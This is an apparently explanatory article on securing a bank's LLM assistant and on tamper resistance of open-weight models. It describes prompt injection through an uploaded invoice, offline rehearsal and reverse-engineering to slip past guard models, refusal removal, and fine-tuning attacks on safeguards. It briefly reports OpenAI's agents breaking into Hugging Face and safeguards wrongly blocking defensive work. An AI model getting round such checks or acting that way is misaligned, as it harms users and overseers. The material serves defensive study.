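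| 8. Delivery | Code restores real values only in text for the customer | Keep the stand-ins | Real account numbers reach somebody else |
| 9. Logs and training data | A second masking run with a lower cut-off | Mask the data or remove the record | A phone number that stage 2 missed |

Masking comes before the guards because it changes the text they read, and because an unmasked message could end up in a guard's log. Checks that only return a verdict can run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slowest one. NeMo Guardrails supports this for checks on answers.

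If stage 5 misses the sentence planted in the invoice, stage 6 can stop an email to the outsider, but it can't stop a false claim to Maria that she owes a "release fee". Stage 7 might catch that claim, but only if the bank's policy covers invented charges and the guard can compare the answer with her account.

The bank also has to decide what happens when a check crashes or takes too long. An email can wait for an employee. For a question about opening hours, the application could send a fixed reply that needs no model. If the masking tool fails, the application should not log the message.

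The log should record each check's verdict and score, the versions of the guard and the policy, the action taken, and the masked text. When a customer complains that the assistant refused to discuss her stolen card, an employee can then see whether stage 4 or stage 7 caused the refusal, correct the rule, and rerun the masked conversation.

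## What the protections can and cannot do once the weights are public

The bank's pipeline runs on its own server, but anyone can download the model it uses. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). That is a fair description of a copy on somebody's laptop, but not of the bank's assistant, because customers never get hold of the copy that the bank runs.

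### The case for checks on the bank's server

The argument that external checks protect the bank's application has three premises:

1. Users can reach the bank's assistant only through the bank's server.
2. The server checks everything that goes into the model and comes out of it, and users cannot switch the checks off.
3. The checks stop enough harm to be worth running, even when an attacker knows how they work.

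The customer with bad intent can avoid the bank's server by downloading the same model and running it at home. His copy has no access to the bank's account statements and cannot send email in the bank's name, but it may well write his scam letter. The bank's guard only stops the bank's own system from writing the letter, so it does not protect the pensioner who receives it from him.

The bank can list every program that can call the model and every source of text that the model reads, to verify that there is no other way in. The argument fails if a forgotten test server still accepts messages without any checks, or if nobody thought to check a route such as the text inside an uploaded invoice. These are ordinary mistakes, and the argument would also fail with a closed model.

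Public weights matter for the third premise because the guard is usually public too. An attacker can download it, try thousands of wordings on their own computer and send the bank only one that passes. Adaptive attacks of this kind got past all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. Defenders have four common replies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

If the bank keeps its cut-off private, the attacker can still compute the guard's score for his message but doesn't know which scores the bank blocks. This hardly hinders him, since he can keep rewording the message until its score is far below any plausible cut-off. Hiding the whole guard may not help much either. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), researchers built a copy of ChatGPT's hidden guard by observing its decisions on one type of attack, and the copy was about 86% accurate on another type.

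If the bank trains its guard further on its own private fraud cases, the public version is no longer an exact copy of it. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that one type of attack got past a guard without further training 75% of the time. Further training nearly eliminated this weakness for the variants it covered, but did not make the guard better at detecting harmful content in general. This result supports further training, but it is not evidence that keeping the training data secret adds protection.

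*Logging.* Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives, because an investigator can look at hundreds of messages from one account. They also conceded that there was no reliable evidence on how well such monitoring works, since companies published so little about it. More individual cases are now known. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Such cases show that monitoring finds some offenders, but not what share it misses. A bank has one advantage over most chat services because it knows its customers' names.

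*Account limits.* The bank can suspend an account after a few blocked messages. If each attempt has an independent chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The International AI Safety Report estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt, q, would be about 7%, and attackers limited to three attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. These two figures are calculated and do not come from a test of account limits. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure.

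If the bank runs the public guard unchanged, an attacker who rehearses offline can defeat both logging and account limits. All his failures happen on his own machine, and his first message to the bank gets through. Tuning the guard privately is useful mainly because he can no longer be sure what will pass and has to experiment where the bank can see him. Suppose a wording that passes the public guard has a one-in-five chance of passing the bank's version (an invented figure). He then has a 49% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 99% chance within twenty, so the account limit matters again, and each failure leaves an entry in the log.

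Some of the bank's protections don't depend on secrecy. Emails go only to the address in the customer's file, and searches run with the logged-in customer's rights. Neither rule relies on a score that an attacker could lower, and reading the source code would not help him. Guard models and injection detectors do depend on secrecy to some degree, so the bank should assume that a patient attacker will sometimes get past them.

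### The case against relying on them elsewhere

The stranger who downloads the public weights is in a different position. The argument that the bank's checks do nothing about her has four premises:

1. She can run the weights on a computer that neither the bank nor the model's developer controls.
2. The checks are separate programs, so they are absent unless whoever runs the model installs them.
3. She can cheaply remove the refusals that are in the weights.
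4. No licence reliably stops her.

Each of these has met a serious objection.

The largest open models need costly hardware. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open models require specialised machines while others run on a personal device. The average size of models downloaded from Hugging Face rose 17-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the use of compression rose fivefold over the same period, according to Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4.25 bits per parameter, the rate OpenAI uses for most of gpt-oss, takes up about 4.3 GB.

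People who alter models prefer sizes they can run at home. In 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models deliberately modified to remove refusals, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Someone who can't afford the hardware to run the most capable open model at home can still run one that can write a convincing scam letter, or rent a larger machine by the hour.

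**Hosting firms can run checks.** Many people use open models through a company that runs them on its own machines, and that company can check every request, just as the bank does. The cost of hardware strengthens this objection. If the most capable models are too large for most people's computers, checks at a fairly small number of hosts would cover much of the most dangerous use.

Nobody knows how much use that is. Longpre and colleagues found few reliable sources on how people use open models. They rejected figures from a well-known service that routes requests to hosts, because its users and choice of models are not typical. A host must also be willing to run checks. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it, and others have since published 73 repackaged versions of that model. A firm that only rents out bare machines may never see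 the prompts.

Sites that share model files, such as Hugging Face, have even less control. They can label or delete a file but cannot control what happens after someone downloads it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, of which the platform had flagged only 16.5%. Deletion also comes late. After one account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from the site, copies kept circulating elsewhere. 10a Labs thinks platforms could have more effect on repackaging, because three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged files, while most people who alter models had published only one.

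Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover misuse by someone who rents access from a host that complies, but not by someone who runs the model on their own computer.

Removing refusals no longer takes the skill and money it did a few years ago. In 2026 the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware, as The Irish Times reported in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Google told the newspaper that this is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

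*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report published by WXXI News, says that Hugging Face hosts over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000. These totals overstate the variety of models because many of the files are copies. Using a broader definition, 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged versions between January 2024 and March 2026, so about seven in ten were copies. The copies matter more than the originals to someone looking for an altered model because they are smaller, easier to run and harder to withdraw.

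None of these counts measures harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects built on altered models and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. A single AI model did the classifying, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. Security researchers and police have legitimate uses for a model that never refuses. Removal is also not always complete, since the altered models in a 2025 study by Sokhansanj complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. But the premise requires only that removal is easy, and the evidence for that is strong, and the stranger can also use a model that someone else has already altered.

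Many open-weight models have licences that do not forbid misuse. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found that 61.4% have permissive licences, which grant broad rights and leave practically no room for bans on particular uses. Only 21.2% refer to an acceptable-use policy. A court might not enforce such a policy against someone who never agreed to it, and the developer usually cannot detect a breach.

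Licence restrictions also tend to disappear as other people build on a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences from datasets to models to applications. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, the application built on it kept that type of licence in only 4.2% of cases. The study tracked licence labels, not legal obligations, which may persist after the label is gone. Its sample covers only popular models that declare their training data.

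A licence can still influence a bank, which has lawyers and cares about its reputation. It is unlikely to deter someone who has already decided to do something harmful and probably illegal.

The argument therefore holds against all four objections for small and medium-sized models. It is weaker for the largest models, because a stranger who relies on a host to run them may face the host's checks, although the safeguards the bank installs won't affect her.

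### The bank's data is a separate question

The public weights contain none of the bank's documents, because the application adds Maria's statement to the model's input only for her own conversation. A stranger with a copy of the same model cannot learn her balance from it, even if that copy no longer refuses harmful requests. As with a closed model, the safety of the documents depends on who can log in, which files the search is allowed to open and where the answers go.

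A model that a bank fine-tunes on customer records can memorise parts of them. The bank's checks limit what customers can extract while the model's weights stay on its server, but they don't limit what people can extract once someone steals the weights or the bank publishes them.

The bank may not think of a fine-tuned model as customer data. An employee might share one that only sorts complaints by topic, believing it contains nothing personal, but even models trained for narrow tasks can memorise names from their training data. The bank should mask the records before training, store the model as securely as those records, and encrypt its backups. Masking matters most if the bank plans to publish the model, because the other protections do not apply to downloaded copies.

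### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

The bank may also accidentally weaken the model's own refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. In 2024, He and colleagues found that the harmless examples that did the most damage were those that resembled harmful data in the model's internal calculations. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises this work. A bank that trains its assistant on questions about card fraud might have many such examples.

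Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

L = −average of log P(answer | request), over the training examples

L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the answers in the examples. If all the examples are polite explanations of fees and lost cards, nothing in the formula rewards the model for still refusing to write a scam letter. L would be the same whether the training preserves that behaviour or disrupts it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies fine-tuning on this kind of data, which contains neither harmful content nor refusals. It proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. This would explain why refusals are both easy to lose and possible to restore.

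Newer experiments confirm the effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems made both models substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) likewise states that models adapted to a specialist field often refuse far fewer harmful prompts than the originals.

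It is hard to predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning, and one test may not reveal the loss. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, found that fine-tuning lowers safety and makes safety test results inconsistent. It recommends repeating both the training and the tests. A bank that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model knows even less, because it rarely has the full training recipe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes the options in that case as using the model, rejecting it or repairing it.

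*SafeTune* (2026) presents a library for such repairs. It measures how far a fine-tuned model's refusals have drifted and tries to restore them. The library is meant for the developer who did the fine-tuning. Its free licence covers research and audits but not commercial use, so a bank would need to buy a separate licence.

A guard model is a separate file, so fine-tuning the assistant leaves it unchanged. Suppose that the assistant complies with 5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 30% afterwards (invented figures), and that the guard misses 34.5%, as Llama Guard 3 did in Hu's test. If the two fail independently, the bank's 500 harmful requests a day turn out like this:

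| | Assistant would comply | Guard stops | Harmful answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| After fine-tuning | 150 | 98 | 52 |

The guard now prevents six times as many harmful answers, but nearly six times as many also get through, so the bank should test the assistant's refusals with the same prompts before and after every round of training. It also has to retest any probe it uses, because fine-tuning changes the internal state that the probe reads.

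### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is mostly a mistake. A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

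This supports external checks at the bank, which has context that the model lacks. The bank's code can identify who has logged in, whose statement the assistant has opened and where an email is going.

For the stranger, though, "outside the model" has to mean the places where attackers use a model's output, which Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. In an email inbox, for example, scanners and lists of dangerous links can stop a phishing message. The bank can help by delaying an unusual payment and calling the customer first, whether a person, a closed model or an altered open one wrote the message that fooled her. These measures take up the bank's and its customers' time, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

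They allow exceptions. For example, training a model to refuse requests for sexual material involving children makes sense, because such material is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to their essay, goes further and argues that developers should decide case by case whether a measure belongs in the model, in the system around it or in the place where people use it. That seems right and is compatible with most of the original essay.

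In 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Since then, Anthropic has said that its closed model Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, as Hedlin reports. Their method of comparing the risk of an open release with the risk that already exists still works, but the answer for cybersecurity may have changed.

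### The open letter and its critics

The same disagreement reached Washington in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. The letter had 77 signatories three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and the final list has more than 270, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

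The signatories argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. They concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks" because the original developer loses control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and fix more weaknesses than a few closed companies would.

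Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company has never called for a ban and regards open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He thinks capable open models could be riskier than closed ones because guardrails are very difficult to apply, use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the models. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Hedlin also opposes a ban and wants the US government to pay for safer open models instead.

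Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or tools for open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But they agree on more than the headlines suggested. Most importantly here, both accept that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's supporters can point to Hugging Face, which turned to open models when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. The safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its defensive work as an attack and blocked it. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. One incident and one feared scenario cannot settle the question, and the answer may well differ between cybersecurity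 and biology.

The letter's claim that openness helps people develop safeguards is more convincing for applications like the bank's. Outside researchers could measure the faults in Llama Guard and Privacy Filter because they could run both tools, and the bank can retrain either one. For the stranger's copy, Amodei's argument is stronger, because an improved safeguard protects nobody if the computer's owner leaves it out.

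### The four people and the protections

| Protection | Ordinary customer | Customer with bad intent | Outsider with the invoice | Stranger with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | May refuse a harmless question | Stops many blunt requests, but perhaps fewer after fine-tuning | Little help, since the customer's request is harmless | Little, since she can remove it or download an altered copy |
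| Guard model | Catches some bad answers and blocks some harmless questions | Stops many attempts, but fewer if he can study the guard | Little help | None |
| Masking | Keeps her card number out of the logs | Leaves less to find if he gets into the logs | Makes a stolen email useless if it contains only stand-ins | Keeps masked records out of a fine-tuned copy that she might obtain |
| Access control | Keeps other people out of her files | Blocks other customers' statements | Limits a theft to the files of the customer who uploads the invoice | Protects the bank's documents, which her copy does not contain |
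| Detector for planted instructions | Protects her when she uploads a bad file | Catches some attempts to override the bank's instructions | Stops familiar attacks, but misses some new ones | None |
| Limits on email and tools | Make some tasks less convenient | Limit what he can make the assistant do | Stop the theft by email even when the model is fooled | None |
| Logs and account limits | Help staff correct a wrongful refusal | Limit his attempts and may identify him | Little help, since he has no account | None, unless she uses a host that keeps its own |
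| Licence terms | None | None | None | Forbid some uses, with little chance of enforcement |

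## Protections trained into the weights themselves

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all the weights without the external checks that an application puts around them. Some researchers therefore try to make the weights themselves hard to misuse. They have to finish this work before the model is released because, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, a developer can't control how other people train an open model afterwards.

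Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to help anyone make a biological weapon. Refusal training teaches the model to decline such requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. *Unlearning* is further training that tries to remove the knowledge, for example by turning the model's internal state into random noise whenever it processes text about the topic. The developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the knowledge.

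Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many further training steps a protection withstands. In each step, the training program adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. Refusal training fails within a few steps, according to the forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Unlearning ought to last longer, because the attacker would have to teach the model something it no longer knows.

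### How much unlearned knowledge comes back

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on Llama 3 8B. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. After applying each protection, they tried 26 kinds of further training meant to bring the knowledge back, by default for 500 steps. These are the average results for biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%:

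| | Accuracy in other subjects | Biosecurity, before tampering | Biosecurity, after tampering | Share of the lost accuracy that returned (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | – |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| TAR (the team's own method) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |

Before tampering, a model treated with either of the two unlearning methods does only slightly better than guessing on biosecurity and loses less than two points in other subjects. A short period of further training restores most of the lost biosecurity accuracy. Either the model relearned the material very quickly, or the unlearning methods left much of it in the weights.

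### Training against simulated attackers

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, starts with ordinary unlearning and then trains the model against simulated attackers. For biosecurity, the team ran 750 rounds of this loop:

1. Copy the current model and train the copy for 64 steps, as somebody trying to recover the knowledge might.
2. Measure how confidently the tampered copy predicts texts on the restricted topic.
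3. Do the same with other simulated attackers and average the results.
4. Adjust the original model so that tampered copies of it would do worse, while it continues to handle ordinary text as before.

In mathematical terms, the loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ), D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ, D_retain)

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has trained them further, and E for the average over those attackers.
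- D_TR is a collection of texts on the restricted topic. L_TR is a penalty that rises when the tampered model is confident about the next word in them.
- D_retain is a collection of texts on subjects that the model should still know. L_retain is a penalty that rises when the model predicts them less well or when its internal state on them drifts from where it was before the loop began.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each penalty counts. For biosecurity, the team used 4 and 1.

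TAR penalises what the model reveals after someone tampers with it, whereas ordinary unlearning would use θ in place of attack(θ) and so penalise only what the model reveals before tampering.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier approach, making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the model learned to produce huge errors in the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Making the tampered model uncertain about every next word obstructed the simulated attack throughout.

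The protection lowered accuracy in other subjects by 12.6 points, about 30% of the unprotected model's lead over guessing. Across biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, the average loss was 10.6 points. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model.

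The average of 35.2% in the table also overstates how well TAR holds up against an attacker, who needs only one attack that works. The average would be the same if two of the 26 attacks restored all the knowledge and the other 24 left accuracy at about 32%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was weaker against some kinds of further training that differed from the simulated ones.

### The same defence under slightly different tests

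*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and a related method, RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after further training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They had used the training examples in the same order every time, so every run gave the same result.

Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code and settings, but the protection failed when they shuffled the examples and repeated the training five times. Repeating the attack with different random orders also defeated TAR. Results could change just as much when the team used a different program for the same training, slightly altered its settings, or changed the template around the test questions.

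The version of the TAR paper that Qi's team examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds, and several members of Qi's team are thanked in its acknowledgments for discussions.

They also found that "unlearned" information was often still in the model and easy to recover, and that a low WMDP score did not always mean the knowledge was gone. This makes the second explanation for the table above more likely, at least for part of the knowledge.

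Qi and colleagues compare such defences to safes rather than concluding that they are worthless. One common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack or a bigger drill, and a buyer can rely on it because it is so narrow. Claims about open-weight models should likewise state which attacks a protection withstands and for how long.

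By 2026, researchers had a common test, in which Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, one of them TAR. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. This limit excluded models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be of much use. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74.

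Hossain and colleagues also cite Casper and colleagues, who observed that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find resistance to several hundred at best. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that counting training steps misses part of the problem, because people who run a model themselves can sometimes get around its protections with less effort by leaving the weights unchanged.

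There is strong evidence that trained refusals do not provide durable protection. Models that never learned the dangerous material have done considerably better, but Hossain and colleagues did not focus on them.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models from scratch on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. They filtered the data in two stages. The first stage looks for specialist terms, which a larger language model had collected from 24,453 documents on such subjects, and keeps any text with fewer than two of them in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the texts with two or more terms and tries to separate the worrying ones from ordinary biology.

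The strictest version left out the second stage and removed every text with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, including many harmless scientific texts. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

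The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on a cleaned-up version of WMDP because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the original. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they scored each possible answer separately.

They then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier protections added after the main training had withstood. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but warns that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

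The team also trained the models further on Wikipedia text, which has little to do with biological threats. The scores of the filtered models, which were never taught the restricted topic, did not change on that topic. But models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles the internal processing of a topic after the main training, quickly regained their knowledge of it. The Wikipedia text can hardly have taught them that knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

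Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run that many steps can probably run a few thousand more. They expect suitable training texts to be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP's questions and data cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much a determined group would have to spend. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an attacker has a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance can only raise the cost of the attack.

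The experiment also does not show what would happen in a much more capable model. The unfiltered version answered only about half of the original WMDP questions correctly, and none of the models had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from what it knows.

### When the missing text is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Experts should be able to answer the questions from memory, but other people should need the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

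This matters most for agents that can search the web. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts how the model handles the topic even when the facts are in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood further training together with helpful text in the prompt. The team notes that a person who can find the right text could also just read it, so the model may not add much.

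The team also tried training models on false information about the subject, rather than only leaving them ignorant of it. This did not reliably improve the protection, and it often raised the models' test scores, possibly because they still learned from the false texts how to make good guesses about biology.

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Two other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training either. They suspect that filtering works better against precise scientific facts because these appear in a small share of documents, and a model doesn't learn them without those documents. Insulting somebody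 or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such precise knowledge.

### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

If protections in the weights can fail, a company that wants to publish a model has to ask how dangerous the model would be without them. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models tested this rigorously. OpenAI published such a test the following month, when it released gpt-oss.

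In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled group of attackers with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

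They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

| | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models or people |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best open model, often by a small margin; below human experts at finding errors in lab protocols |
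| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | No comparison; in simulated networks, every model tested failed every task unless it had hints |

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology but would not significantly advance them. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative capability, because the other open models did not get the same harmful training.

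OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. It did not halve them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the study found that the two did about equally well on biology tests once neither refused. This suggests that a developer gains little by cutting the amount of data on a subject without removing the texts that matter. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since half of a large collection may still be plenty to learn from.

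Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their own reasoning, which is that each new model may add only a little risk, but the additions accumulate. If every release scored two points higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best open model before it (an invented figure), ten releases would add 20 points, though each would have looked acceptable on its own. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the risk each model adds.

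### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Cybersecurity has changed a great deal since that study. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, before Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) considers whether society would be safer if everyone had such skills, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

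Thinking Machines' own tests of Inkling covered dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Four outside organisations also tested the model before its release: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage by the model itself. A fine-tuning study then tested the worst that the model could do. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models.

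This is again a comparison with existing models, so OpenAI's warning about accumulating risk applies. Thinking Machines did look beyond test scores, asking whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling handles images and sound or because it is easy to customise.

The company also argues for releasing models in stages. A developer might first offer access through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines, or give vetted defenders access before others. It would widen access only when the evidence supports doing so. This gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer withdraw the model at any stage before it releases the weights.

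The stages of Inkling's release were short. Thinking Machines released the full weights on the day of the announcement and held back only those of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until after further testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Both were public by the end of the month. The smaller model may matter more to the stranger because it is much cheaper to rent a machine that can run it. Inkling has about a trillion parameters and Inkling-Small has 276 billion, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. At four bits per parameter, that comes to roughly 500 GB and 138 GB, neither of which fits on an ordinary home computer.

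### What the bank can use

A bank that downloads a finished model cannot filter its original training data. It can choose a model whose developer filtered the data, but the filtering will be hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several large developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

Even perfect filtering of the training data would not solve the bank's main problems. Writing a scam letter, like writing Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, takes only ordinary writing skills that the assistant needs for its job. If the developer removed every text about card fraud, the assistant would also be less able to help a victim. A model that has learned to recognise and calm an angry customer has presumably read enough rude messages to write insults itself.

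Filtering the training data doesn't prevent leaks of Maria's balance either, because the balance is in the prompt, and a model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt.

The findings about unlearning are more directly useful. If the bank discovers that it has fine-tuned its assistant on unmasked customer records, it should delete that version, mask the records and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model. Making the existing model unlearn the names and numbers would be quicker, but in the studies described here, supposedly unlearned material often came back. Those studies mainly tested scientific knowledge, so they don't show how well unlearning would work on phone numbers.

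Filtering has one advantage over refusal training, which is that a bank fine-tuning its model would be less likely to restore a dangerous ability by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but in *Deep Ignorance* it did not give the model the knowledge that had been filtered out of its training data.

The bank can ask whether the developer of each model it compares tested that model with its refusals removed, and who else tested it that way. The answers are more relevant to what the stranger could do with her copy than to the bank's own assistant. The bank still has to test the assistant itself, and should check general ability as well as safety, because a protection like TAR could cause wrong answers to customers that outweigh the benefit of removing biological knowledge no customer asks about.
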